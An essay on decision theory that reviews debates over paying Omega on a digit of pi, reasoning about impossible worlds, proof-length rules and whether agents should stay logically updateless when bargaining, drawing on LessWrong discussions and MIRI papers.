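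This works well for a program that keeps its knowledge of arithmetic in one replaceable part, but an agent may not be built that way. Dai asked what Omega should do if the problem concerned the number 1 instead of a digit of pi. Omega would have to alter a great deal of the agent's thinking to find out what it would do if 1 were even. Dai could see no objectively right way to do this, so the result would depend on how Omega was programmed. Nesov agreed that the alteration would be hard, but thought it differed only in degree from changing one digit.

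It would also help if Omega picked at random which digit of pi to use. Some digits are even, so Omega would pick an even one in some possible world, and the logical coin would become an ordinary coin. Slepnev rules this out by supposing that the only world the agent cares about contains an Omega whose program always uses the millionth digit.

Slepnev accepted jacobt's point. Whether the digit is odd or even, the world where it has the other parity is impossible, so Omega has to reason about an impossible world to follow its own rule. The problem then starts to look as hard to state as to solve. Dai replied that his original example avoids this difficulty. In it, two agents with different goals bargain over a logical coin, and part of their task is to work out how each would judge the other in the impossible world, so the problem statement doesn't have to specify this. Slepnev was not convinced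 that this made much difference. I think Dai is right about the problem statement, but his agents still need a way to reason about the impossible world, which Omega lacked.

### Why classical logic gives no answer

One might hope that Omega could assume that the digit is even and deduce what the agent would do. If the digit is in fact odd, however, Omega can deduce anything it likes:

1. The digit is odd. (This is a theorem.)
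2. So either the digit is odd or the agent pays.
3. Suppose that the digit is even, and therefore not odd.
4. Then, by step 2, the agent pays.

The same proof works with "refuses" in place of "pays", so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both theorems. Both proofs rely on the principle of explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement.

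Mathematicians nonetheless reason about false assumptions all the time. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that in 1993 a mathematician could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Since Andrew Wiles completed the proof of the theorem in 1994, we have also been able to deduce that if the theorem were false, 1 would equal 2. The first claim still seems better than the second. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part is impossible a counterpossible, and a theory of counterpossibles would have to explain why some are better than others.

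Counterpossibles are hard to avoid even in decision problems that don't involve pi. An agent that runs a fixed program has only one possible output, so it needs counterpossibles to compare that output with the alternatives, as in functional decision theory.

### Trusting the shorter proof

In the same discussion, Slepnev proposed fixing this by comparing the lengths of the proofs. If two conditionals with the same impossible assumption lead to different results, Omega should trust the one with the shorter proof.

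Suppose the shortest proof that the digit is odd takes a million lines, because it has to go through the whole calculation. An agent is programmed to work out whether the digit is even and to pay if it is. Omega can prove in perhaps 200 lines that this agent pays if the digit is even. The proof assumes that the digit is even instead of calculating it, infers that the agent's calculation will return "even", and follows the program to the instruction to pay.

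The proof that the agent refuses must be far longer. If Omega could also prove in a few hundred lines that the agent refuses if the digit is even, it could join the two proofs together. The digit cannot be even if its being even would make the agent both pay and refuse, so the joined proof would show in under a thousand lines that the digit is odd. We assumed that this takes a million. More generally, let m and n be the lengths of the two proofs, and let L be the length of the shortest proof that the digit is odd. Then, apart from a few lines for joining them,

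**m + n ≥ L**

Therefore, at most one of the conditionals can have a proof much shorter than L/2. In the example, any proof that the agent refuses needs at least about 999,800 lines, and the principle of explosion gives one that is slightly over a million lines long. Omega should conclude that the agent would pay.

The rule is much less helpful when the coin is easy to settle. If somebody found a 50-line proof that the digit is odd, explosion would yield both conditionals in a little over 50 lines, so the 200-line proof about the agent would no longer be the shortest. One participant in the discussion asked why an agent should lose money because it could not arrange to have a shorter proof about itself. The reply was that a logical coin may need to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If Omega's coin were a statement like "1 = 1", even an ordinary agent would have known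 the result in advance and had no reason to bind itself to pay.

Proof lengths also depend on which axioms a reasoner starts with. Another participant suggested looking at how the lengths change when a reasoner adds theorems to its axioms, which would mean that different agents, or one agent at different times, could disagree about what would follow from an impossible assumption. For example, once Omega has calculated the digit, it could add "the digit is odd" to its axioms, and any statement could then be proved from "the digit is even" in a few lines. Omega therefore has to set aside the result of its calculation to use Slepnev's rule.

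### A predictor that might reward everybody

Slepnev later made the problem precise using proofs of different lengths. The agent can find only short proofs, while the predictor can also find medium-length ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. Neither can find the long proof needed to settle the digit. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 when it finds a medium-length proof that, if the digit is even, the agent pays. The agent looks for short proofs of how much it would receive or lose from each choice in the odd world and in the even world, adds the two amounts for each choice, and makes the choice with the larger total.

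This agent pays. It can show with a short proof that paying brings $10,000 in the odd world and costs $100 in the even one, for a total of $9,900. Refusing could be better only if the predictor also rewarded agents that refuse, and it doesn't. The predictor can prove that such an agent refuses. If it could also prove that the agent would pay if the digit were even, the two results together would prove that the digit is odd, which by assumption takes a long proof.

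The flaw is that we know the digit is hard to settle and the agent does not. For all it can prove, the predictor might find a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. By the principle of explosion, the predictor could then prove of any agent whatever that it would pay if the digit were even, and would reward everybody:

| Choice | Even world | Odd world, predictor can't settle the digit | Odd world, predictor can settle the digit |
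|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

If the predictor can settle the digit, refusing totals $10,000, which is better than $9,900. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium-length proof settles the digit. That includes proving that no medium-length proof leads to a contradiction, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. Short proofs cannot do this. The agent makes the choice that Slepnev wanted, but only because it finds no proof of what refusing would bring, and it does so without comparing paying with refusing.

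Slepnev saw this as the main difficulty with logical coins. An agent too weak to calculate the digit also cannot prove that the digit is hard to calculate, so it cannot rule out finding the answer soon.

Another contributor replied that the agent does not need proof, because it could judge from experience that digits like this one are hard to work out, much as cryptographers judge that certain codes are hard to break. If the agent assigns probability h to the predictor being unable to work out the digit, refusing is worth (1 − h) × $10,000, and paying is better whenever h is above 0.01. An agent that has no idea whether the digit is hard should take seriously the chance that the predictor has worked it out. Slepnev conceded that a logical inductor might quickly become confident that the digit is hard. His result therefore counts against agents that rely entirely on proofs, and it shows that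 an agent with a logical prior needs probabilities for how hard a mathematical question is as well as for its answer.

### Two attempts at a general method

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been looking for a general account of counterpossibles. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe one method based on diagrams and another based on proofs, and explain where each fails.

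The diagram has a node for every relevant algorithm, with arrows to whatever depends on it. To evaluate an action, the agent sets its own algorithm's node to that action and follows the arrows to work out the consequences. Suppose two identical agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One node determines both agents' moves, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. If the opponent instead copies the agent's move 80 per cent of the time and makes the opposite move otherwise, the diagram also needs a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

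These calculations are easy once somebody has drawn the diagram, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general way to draw it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm when an opponent runs it in another programming language or in a deliberately scrambled form. It would also need to know how changing one algorithm's output affects algorithms that never refer to it, such as an opponent's algorithm that relies on a rough model of the agent. With a logical coin, somebody would have to decide which other mathematical facts change along with the millionth digit.

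The proof-based method needs no diagram. It takes a program for the agent and a program for the agent's surroundings, and lists the outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it tries each action in turn and looks for a proof that if the agent takes this action, the outcome follows. It chooses the first action for which it finds one. In the game between identical agents, it finds no proof that either action leads to 3. It moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. (The method has to know whether a proof exists anywhere, which no real computer can always find out. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, because they want a definition of the best action more than a practical program.)

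But explosion can make this method give the wrong answer. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the method to find the best action for an agent whose program always chooses Low. The method starts with the outcome worth 3 and happens to try Med first. Because the agent provably does not choose Med, "if the agent chooses Med, the outcome is 3" is a theorem. The method finds a proof of it and returns Med as the best action, although Med would have led to the outcome worth 2.

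An agent that uses the method on itself is safe from this particular mistake. If it were provable that such an agent would not take some action, it would also be provable that this action leads to the best outcome. The search would then stop in its first round, either at that action or at another that provably leads to the best outcome. It cannot stop at the first action without contradicting the proof that the agent doesn't take it. If it stops at the other, the agent takes that action and gets the best outcome. In every other case, there is no action that the agent provably avoids, so there is no misleading proof of this kind.

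Even so, Soares and Fallenstein found it troubling that the method could go wrong about such a simple agent. The method also fails when the relevant proofs don't exist, as can happen when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. It doesn't extend easily to chance events, where the agent needs expected utilities instead of guaranteed outcomes. The natural approach would be to calculate the expected utility given that the agent's program returns a certain action. But the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so when the program provably does not return the action, the calculation divides 0 by 0. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists, but thought a better theory of logical uncertainty might help.

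Logical induction, published the next year with Soares as a co-author, helps only partly. A logical inductor has to give an impossible world some weight until the theorem prover has ruled that world out. If the proof takes a long time to find, the inductor's beliefs about that world are probably reasonable. Once the theorem prover finds the proof, the weight falls towards 0 and the division problem returns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, still calls it unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such cases. Omega asks for the $100 only after the agent has had time to calculate the digit, so an agent that relied on a logical inductor would have to use the beliefs it held before the calculation.

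## The case for logical updatelessness

An agent is logically updateless if it keeps following the policy that was best according to its logical prior, even after it has worked out the mathematics. The main arguments for logical updatelessness come from a bargaining problem that Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in March 2012 and the discussion that followed.

### Paperclips and staples

In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), you wake up as a paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Omega tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it to be odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put you in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put a staples maximizer in control.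 You check the calculation and confirm that the digit is odd.

A staples maximizer then asks you to hand over the universe. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted to commit to a deal in which whoever got control gave it to the other.

| | Digit odd (you have control) | Digit even (staples maximizer has control) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| Deal | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

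Suppose that you value every paperclip equally and that your logical prior gives the even digit a weight of q. The deal is worth q × 10²⁰ paperclips to you, and having no deal is worth (1 − q) × 10¹⁰. The deal is therefore better when

**q ÷ (1 − q) > 10⁻¹⁰**

For the deal to be worthwhile, q has to be above roughly one in ten billion. If q is one half, you can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips with the deal and 5 × 10⁹ without it. The staples maximizer can expect the same numbers of staples. But if you update on the digit, q becomes 0, and under the deal you give up 10¹⁰ paperclips and get none in return.

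These figures assume that the staples maximizer would hand over control if and only if you would. The inequality for the estate trade allows for less dependable partners. Here too, at even odds, r (how much the other side's gift depends on your policy) needs to be only slightly above 10⁻¹⁰.

Ordinary doubt about your arithmetic is not a reason to hand over control, even with a threshold this low and even though hardly anyone can be sure of a long calculation to one part in ten billion. Doubting the digit is different from doubting which universe you have. If you and Omega both made a mistake and the digit is really even, you still control a universe that can produce only 10¹⁰ paperclips, and the staples maximizer still has nothing to give you. The weight q has to go to a world where the staples maximizer is in control, and an agent that updates on the fact that it is in control gives that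 world no weight.

The threshold also depends heavily on how you value paperclips. One of Dai's readers noticed that he instinctively valued them linearly when he imagined branches of a quantum universe, but by their logarithm when he was unsure of the mathematics, and he could not justify the difference. If n paperclips are worth log₁₀(n + 1), the deal is worth about 20q and no deal is worth about 10 × (1 − q), so the deal is better only if q is above about 1/3. You would still accept at even odds, but you would refuse if you thought the digit had a one in four chance of being even.

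Neither agent gains from the deal if their goals are directly opposed. A reader of Slepnev's post on logical coins imagined one agent that maximises paperclips minus staples and another that maximises staples minus paperclips. At even odds, the first agent's expected utility is 0 without the deal, because 10¹⁰ paperclips in one world cancel 10¹⁰ staples in the other. It is still 0 with the deal, which increases both numbers equally.

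Dai did not say whether the staples maximizer was right. If it is, we should apparently act as if we had agreed to the deals we would have made without knowing certain logical facts that we now know. He asked how far to take this, since we could also consider the deals we would have made if we hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. He also asked whether, if the staples maximizer is wrong, you should have refused the deal even *before* you knew the digit. That is hard to believe when the deal multiplies your expected paperclips by ten billion. In 2019, in reply to the question *What are the open problems in Human Rationality?*, Dai still listed how logical uncertainty interacts with decision theory and bargaining as an open problem.

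### Choosing before the digit is known

Vladimir Nesov's first answer was that you should keep the universe. He thought agents in different worlds coordinate by reasoning from what they have in common. They have to ignore the result of an ordinary coin flip, because they have seen different results. But both maximizers can calculate the digit of pi, so any plan they arrive at together can use it. Since the digit is odd, the staples maximizer has nothing to offer, and in Nesov's words "you take the whole pie".

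Dai replied by moving the choice earlier. Suppose Omega explains the arrangement before you can calculate the digit, and offers to replace you with another agent that wants paperclips but will later hand over control. If you accept, you have a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips. If you decline, you have a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Dai asked what decision theory would decline, and how it could justify doing so.

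Nesov said he would rather wait and calculate the digit first, if he could. But if you expect to keep the universe once you find the digit is odd, waiting is worth only 5 × 10⁹ paperclips, while accepting at once is worth 5 × 10¹⁹. So you would pay a great deal to decide before calculating, just as an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold before the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

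Nesov then described the game in terms of a winner, the agent that the digit puts in control of the universe, and a loser. If the winner hands over the universe, it gets 0 and the loser gets 10²⁰ of what the loser wants. If the winner keeps the universe, it gets 10¹⁰ and the loser gets 0. Agents that don't know which of them has won do best to agree that the winner will hand over control. But an agent that knows it has won can only choose between 0 and 10¹⁰, and an agent that knows it has lost has nothing to bargain with. Finding out the digit therefore leaves both the winner and the loser with less than they could have expected before.

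This seemed wrong to Nesov, who thought there should be some way to keep the larger prize available. He briefly changed his mind and argued that nothing was wrong, because knowledge makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, so the loser's prize naturally shrinks. Then he returned to his original view and said he no longer knew how to decide in such problems. Dai replied that he was similarly unsure.

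Information often destroys opportunities for trade. Two neighbours who would have agreed to share the risk of fire have no deal to make once one of them has lost his house. If they signed a contract before the fire, the one whose house survived has to pay, even though he now knows that he gets nothing in return. This example explains why an agent would want to be bound in advance, but the paperclip maximizer never signed a contract, and the example doesn't explain why it should act as if it had.

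### The successor argument

Vladimir Slepnev gave a more explicit argument, first in a chat with Dai and then in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. It uses counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of pi in place of the coin, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A good decision theory does what it would have committed itself to doing in advance.
2. Committing oneself in advance can be treated as writing a successor, a program that will act in one's place.
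3. Suppose that an agent too weak to calculate the digit has to write a program P, which will face Omega with as much computing power as it needs. The agent gets whatever P wins and loses whatever P pays.
4. All the agent has to decide is whether P pays when Omega asks. Writing P therefore amounts to supplying one bit, a single yes or no.
5. Supplying "yes" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
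6. So an agent that bets on digits of pi should write a program that pays. By the first premise, it should also pay if it faces Omega itself, even after calculating the digit.

If odd and even digits are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950. It is worth taking whenever the probability of an odd digit is above 1/101, or about 1%.

When the program P hands over the money, it will have a proof that the digit is even. Slepnev observed that, to P, this looks like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. He concluded that an updateless agent seems to need a logical prior as well as its ordinary prior over physical worlds. The agent's creator would write this logical prior into it, and the agent would never revise it. Slepnev called this conclusion startling and asked readers whether they could find a way to avoid it.

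One way out is to reject the first premise, as anyone who refuses to pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss already does. The argument is therefore addressed mainly to people who accept updatelessness in the ordinary case. A reader of Slepnev's post asked whether anybody had proved that doing what you would have committed to always turns out at least as well as the alternatives. Another replied that this cannot be proved, since there could be a universe where agents are punished for committing themselves in advance. No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, is an example. Still, the case for the premise is strong if the only goal is to maximize expected value according to a given prior. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a later critique, grants that updatelessness is exactly what you need for that goal.

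The fifth premise treats a guess about mathematics as an ordinary probability. Slepnev thought this might be the weak point, and that perhaps his argument showed only that it is strange to represent logical uncertainty this way. One of his readers defended the comparison by imagining an ordinary fact written down and locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who has not solved the problem knows neither the answer nor what is in the safe. The two kinds of ignorance feel the same and give her the same reasons for betting. If a bet on the contents is worth $4,950 to her, it would be odd for her to refuse a bet on the combination with the same odds and stakes.

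The argument is especially awkward for an agent that is updateless about coins but updates on mathematics. It would replace itself with an agent that pays if it got the chance before it could calculate the digit. It therefore fails the self-recommendation test that updateless agents pass with ordinary coins, although here too the test matters less once the agent knows the result.

### How much ignorance the argument preserves

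Slepnev's argument does not require an agent to doubt everything it could conceivably have doubted. The agent that writes P doesn't know the millionth digit, but it may well know that the first digit is 3 and that 1 + 1 = 2. If Omega's offer depended on one of these known facts, the agent would know which side of the bet would win, so it would have no reason to write a program that paid for the sake of a world where 1 + 1 is something else.

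One participant in the discussion of Dai's problem answered Dai's question about how far to go by suggesting that an agent should keep whatever logical uncertainty it had when it could make its most general commitment. For an AI, the first such moment seems to be when its programmers wrote it. If they were unsure of the millionth digit, the AI may go on treating it as uncertain. Another reader applied this to the paperclip maximizer and thought that a builder who wanted paperclips and couldn't calculate the digit would have built it to take the deal.

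This makes the conclusion less extravagant, but it is still somewhat strange. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that what was hard for the program's author may be obvious to the program. The parity of the millionth digit might be as obvious to a successor with enough computing power as 2 + 2 = 4 is to us, and the successor would still have to pay.

The argument's implications are also unclear for an agent that nobody designed with such offers in mind. The same participant distinguished the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of what decision theory to follow oneself. He thought a logical prior was very likely the right answer to the first question, but Dai was asking the second, which seemed much harder. Dai's paperclip maximizer wakes up in control of a universe and finds that the digit is odd. Inferring a reason for this agent from the writer's choice requires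 the first premise, which Slepnev's argument does not independently support.

### Does the program have only one bit to choose?

Nesov objected to the fourth premise. The agent writing P cannot calculate the digit, but it could write a program that calculates the digit first and then acts on the result, so it need not settle on a single yes or no in advance. In Nesov's view, a policy can depend on a fact the program can calculate later, just as it can depend on an observation the program can make later.

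Tyrrell McAllister replied that in this case the extra freedom makes no difference, because P is asked for money only if the digit is even. Consider the four rules that P might follow once Omega asks:

| Rule for P | What P does when Omega asks |
|---|---|
| Always pay | Pays |
| Pay only if the digit is even | Pays |
| Pay only if the digit is odd | Refuses |
| Never pay | Refuses |

Being asked already gives P all the information that the calculation would. The four rules reduce to two, and the writer still has one bit to choose. Slepnev had at first conceded that Nesov's objection defeated his argument, but he later withdrew the concession.

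Nesov accepted that there was only one bit, but said that it should be "don't cooperate". With an ordinary coin, being asked tells an agent which of two worlds it is in, without changing what either is worth. With a digit of pi, being asked also tells it that the other world was never possible. One branch of the policy thus carries news about the value of the other branches, and Nesov didn't know how an updateless agent should reason about that. (Nesov's further claim, that a world deserves no weight once the agent knows it to be impossible, is an argument against logical updatelessness in general.)

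However, P gets this news and its author does not. The author knows that P will be certain of the digit if Omega asks, and has already counted the $100 that P will lose in that case. It calculates that a program that pays is worth $4,950 and one that refuses is worth nothing. Nesov's answer may be right for an agent that decides after being asked, but it would be bad advice for P's author. The one-bit dispute therefore doesn't refute the successor argument as an argument about what to build. The disagreement is again about whether P, if it were free to reconsider, should do what its author wanted.

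### Similar games with the roles reversed

Slepnev also offered a simpler reason to pay. About half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent that might meet many different Omegas, each with its own mathematical question, does better if it always pays. The same reasoning applies to the two maximizers. Suppose that 10,000 pairs of them play Dai's game, each pair with a different digit of pi, and that half of the digits are odd. The paperclip maximizers get 10²⁰ paperclips in each of the 5,000 games with an even digit if all the agents hand over control, but only 10¹⁰ in each of the 5,000 with an odd digit if none of them do.

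A reader of Slepnev's post thought the real reason for the paperclip maximizer to hand over the universe was that staples maximizers elsewhere will cooperate too. There may be a vast number of universes where agents play games of this sort, with the roles reversed in almost exactly half of them. He noted that the argument doesn't depend on pi. It would also apply if Omega flew to a planet, found two agents with unrelated goals and offered one of them a choice between a small gain for itself and a far larger one for the other.

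All of these games would be actual, so an agent could accept the argument without giving any weight to impossible worlds. It would have to care about paperclips in other universes, and its choice would have to be linked to the choices of staples maximizers there. But by the same calculation as before, handing over control would be worthwhile if there were more than about one game with the roles reversed for every ten billion like its own.

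The other games do need to use different digits or assign the roles differently. An ordinary coin toss may have landed the other way somewhere in a large universe, but the millionth digit of pi is odd everywhere. If every Omega used that digit and the same rule for assigning control, no staples maximizer could ever reciprocate.

Slepnev himself suspected that appealing to other Omegas was cheating, and Nesov agreed. An agent that pays for this reason is coordinating with the players of other games, whereas Dai's problem concerns a single game with a single digit. Slepnev suggested asking instead which decision theory would do well at problems *like* this one. Nesov answered that taking the whole pie does very well at such problems, because the agent gets all of each pie it is offered. Dividing all the pies at once is a different problem, and an agent can treat it differently without having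 been wrong about the single pie. Nesov thought that if we cannot separate the thought experiment from its other instances, we should restate it to include them, and Slepnev accepted this.

Nesov is right that the role-reversal argument changes the problem. It gives an agent a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on logical updatelessness, much as almost anyone would have a reason to pay an Omega who returned every day. The argument may also partly explain why cooperating in Dai's original problem is intuitively appealing, since it is hard to imagine such an offer without imagining others like it.

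The argument matters in practice, though, because it draws attention to how Omega chooses its question. One of Dai's readers thought you should cooperate if Omega used a quantum coin to pick which digit of pi to check. If Omega instead searched for a position where the digit was odd, the answer would depend on why it wanted an odd one. An Omega that knows pi and always picks digits that suit it could take money from a trusting agent indefinitely.

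Evidence that a bet was chosen arbitrarily might reassure such an agent. In another exchange, a participant offered to reward people if the 10¹⁰th digit of pi was 0, 2 or 5, and explained that he had picked these numbers because we have ten fingers. He had decided between rewarding and punishing by an equally arbitrary rule about letters of the alphabet. Someone replied that if he could verify that this was the whole explanation, he would treat the outcome as a random event with a probability of 0.3. He was willing to keep paying on such bets even when the answer looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, because an honest attempt at randomness gives nobody a way to drain his money.

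### Fixing the weights now or bargaining later

Dai thought the same question could arise for two people who are building an AI together and have to negotiate over its goals. They don't know how capable the AI will be, or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals. These are largely logical facts, which somebody with enough time could work out from the design. The builders could agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions. Or they could give the AI both utility functions and let it set the weights later, when it knows more, using a formal bargaining rule.

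Suppose that the AI will be able to achieve either 100 units of utility for one builder or 10 for the other, or any mixture in proportion, and that neither builder knows whose goal will be the easy one. With equal weights, the AI will put everything into the easy goal. If it waits and then uses the Nash bargaining solution, with 0 for both as the outcome without a deal, it will split its resources equally:

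| Arrangement | Builder with the easy goal | Builder with the hard goal | Expected utility for each beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix equal weights now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Bargain when the facts are known | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |

Both builders do better in expectation by fixing the weights now. But one of them will end up with nothing, and will probably think they chose the wrong weights.

An earlier example of Dai's shows why agents may have to agree before they know much. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) describes one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to be paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent to be staples. Each counts success as 1 and anything else as 0. They could avoid a destructive war by creating a new AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. The new AI would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if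 the difference was tiny. If the two AIs knew the chances beforehand, the one with the worse prospects would refuse to merge unless it kept nearly an even chance of getting its way. But an AI that maximises a fixed sum has no reason to choose between the goals at random. If neither AI has yet worked out which goal is easier, however, each can expect a nearly even chance from the merger, so both can agree to it.

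The parties also have to agree on what they are ignorant of. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the dollar would otherwise be worth 2. Because the AIs started from different priors, each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess. A merged AI that averaged their priors would give each guess a probability of 0.45 and expect only 1.35 from trying it, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge. Two builders whose logical priors differ could have the same problem, even if they had agreed on how to weight their goals.

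Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agreements made before AI greatly accelerates technological progress. In one example, two great powers each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources, and the loser gets 1 unit. If their utility grows with the logarithm of what they control, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble, so an agreement that gives them 5,000 each is much better for both. There is less to gain from a deal as one side becomes more likely to win. At a 99 per cent chance of winning, the stronger side would want at least 9,120 units, and if it were certain to win, it would want all 10,000.

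The uncertainty can also be mathematical. Forethought describes two mathematicians, one whose research depends on an unproved conjecture being true and one whose research depends on it being false. They agree that whoever's work is vindicated will pay the other, and they ask a friend to arbitrate. This is a trade on a logical coin, but neither mathematician needs to be logically updateless, because they made the agreement before they knew the answer and the friend can hold them to it.

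Committing early is also risky, because people may bind themselves before they have had time to think about what they value. Forethought tentatively favours making some early deals possible, with safeguards such as conditions under which they become void. But if a deal becomes void whenever one party learns something that makes it unattractive to that party, the winner can always escape, and agreeing early no longer has any benefit.

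Dai also mentioned a third option, in which the builders bargain as if they knew less than they do. Suppose they have already worked out that the first builder's goal is the easy one. If they pretend otherwise and adopt equal weights, the first gets 100 and the second gets nothing, although the second could have had 5 by bargaining openly. She would have to give up the 5 because she would have accepted the gamble before she knew she would lose it. A logically updateless builder would agree even without a contract, provided that her logical prior made the two cases equally likely and that her partner would have done the same for her.

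One of Dai's readers suggested conflicting values within a single person as a more everyday example. Someone who cares about both art and relieving suffering could settle on fixed weights for the two and become, in effect, a single agent with one utility function. The reader took Dai's problem to suggest that this person should perhaps keep her conflicting selves separate until she knows more of the relevant logical facts. Another participant agreed that this was the safe default, because one shouldn't throw away information that is easy to keep without knowing that it is irrelevant.

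By the reasoning of the two builders, though, keeping the selves apart may be wasteful. If the person lets her values bargain only after she finds out which is easier to serve, the expected payoff for each is 27.5 rather than 50. She could instead have them agree now on how the answer will affect the weights, and still leave room to change her mind about what she values. In practice, it is hard to separate learning how easy her values are to serve from learning what she values, because someone who discovers that art is easy to produce and suffering hard to relieve may also find that she cares about them differently than before.

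## The case against logical updatelessness

### Learning where one is and learning what there is

When Nesov first replaced the coin in his problem with a digit of pi, in 2009, he thought nothing important had changed. He used the new version to expose what he considered a false intuition, that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not. An agent decides by working through hypothetical cases, and these can include a digit it has not calculated as easily as a coin. Nesov concluded that an agent that pays on the coin should also pay on the digit. He was less sure about humans, whose preferences may change once they learn the facts.

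By 2012 he had moved to the opposite view. In the discussion of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, he argued that an agent learns from an ordinary observation where it is among worlds that all keep their value, but can learn from a mathematical fact which worlds exist. On this view, once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, nothing that "happens" in the even world has any value.

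A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* distinguishes opening a box from reading a calculator. A box may be empty in some possible worlds and full in others, so an agent that opens it learns only which of these worlds it might be in. But every working calculator in every world shows the same answer to the same sum, so an agent that reads the display learns something about all of them. UDT treats every observation like opening a box. It assumes that the agent can do all the mathematics in advance, so the list of worlds and their values never changes. If an agent learns a mathematical fact from an observation, it will value its policies differently afterwards, and it could have foreseen this. The commenter did not know how the agent should balance its earlier and later valuations, but thought that it should probably refuse to pay in Slepnev's problem.

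This objection is very strong if the weights measure how real each world is. Even if every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark hypothesizes, the millionth digit of pi is the same in all of them. The objection is much weaker if the weights are beliefs that the agent used to hold. On that reading the heads world doesn't exist either, and the agent pays only because it once thought heads as likely as tails, just as it once thought odd as likely as even. If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, it could perhaps care about impossible worlds too. Another comment under Slepnev's post calls this a type error, because a statement such as "the digit is even" is only a description, and nothing fits it that one could care about.

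The line between the two kinds of fact is also less clear than it looks. One participant asked what a person should think in a deterministic universe, where the laws and the starting state together determine how every coin lands. An agent that knew both but had no time for the calculation would be uncertain about the coin in the same way as about the digit. Martín Soto, who has worked on logical updatelessness with the researcher Abram Demski, appeals to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied any sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths of fact. A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) answered that an agent can draw the boundary for itself, by counting what comes in from outside as observation and what it works out internally as calculation. That seems workable, but it makes the deterministic coin a matter of calculation, like the digit, at least for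 an agent that knows the laws and the starting state.

Nesov's case for keeping the universe relied on both maximizers knowing the digit, but he then noticed that the bargain might involve four agents instead of two. In the actual world, where the digit is odd, the paperclip maximizer controls the universe, not the staples maximizer. In the impossible world their roles are reversed, and both have "verified" that the digit is even. If all four have to reach a joint decision, they must set aside any beliefs they don't all share, including those about the digit, which makes the bargain attractive again.

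The impossible pair could work out that they were impossible. Nesov compared them to a theory that proves its own inconsistency but in which one can still reason. If the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, adding the claim that they are inconsistent produces such a theory without creating a contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because this theory is consistent, whereas a theory that gets the millionth digit wrong contradicts itself, as calculating the digit would show. Nesov ended by saying that he was confused and did not know how to think about such decisions.

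In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by running an altered copy of the agent whose calculation always returns "even", an agent that sees "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the copy. It should still think the two cases equally likely, so paying has its usual expected value. But the agent has to distrust its own arithmetic, and the argument doesn't apply if Omega predicts without running such a copy.

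### Bargains on behalf of worlds where 2 + 2 = 5

Slepnev himself asked whether an agent that has calculated that 2 + 2 = 4 should still "accept bargains that help copies of you" in worlds where the answer is 5. Most people would say no, so a supporter of logical updatelessness has to explain why the millionth digit of pi is different, since calculation settles that too and only takes longer.

The usual reply is that nobody who could design such an agent was ever unsure about 2 + 2, so the logical prior gives the wrong answer no weight. This reply works only if the weight is exactly zero. Suppose that a paperclip maximizer gives 2 + 2 = 5 a weight of 10⁻¹², and that Dai's bargain depends on this sum instead of a digit of pi. The bargain is worthwhile only if that weight is above about 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent refuses. But if the prize is 10³⁰ paperclips instead of 10²⁰, the threshold falls to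 about 10⁻²⁰, and the agent accepts, handing over the universe to gain paperclips in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

An agent could give zero weight to worlds where very simple logical truths are false. But simplicity depends on who is calculating, and a capable successor may find the millionth digit of pi just as simple.

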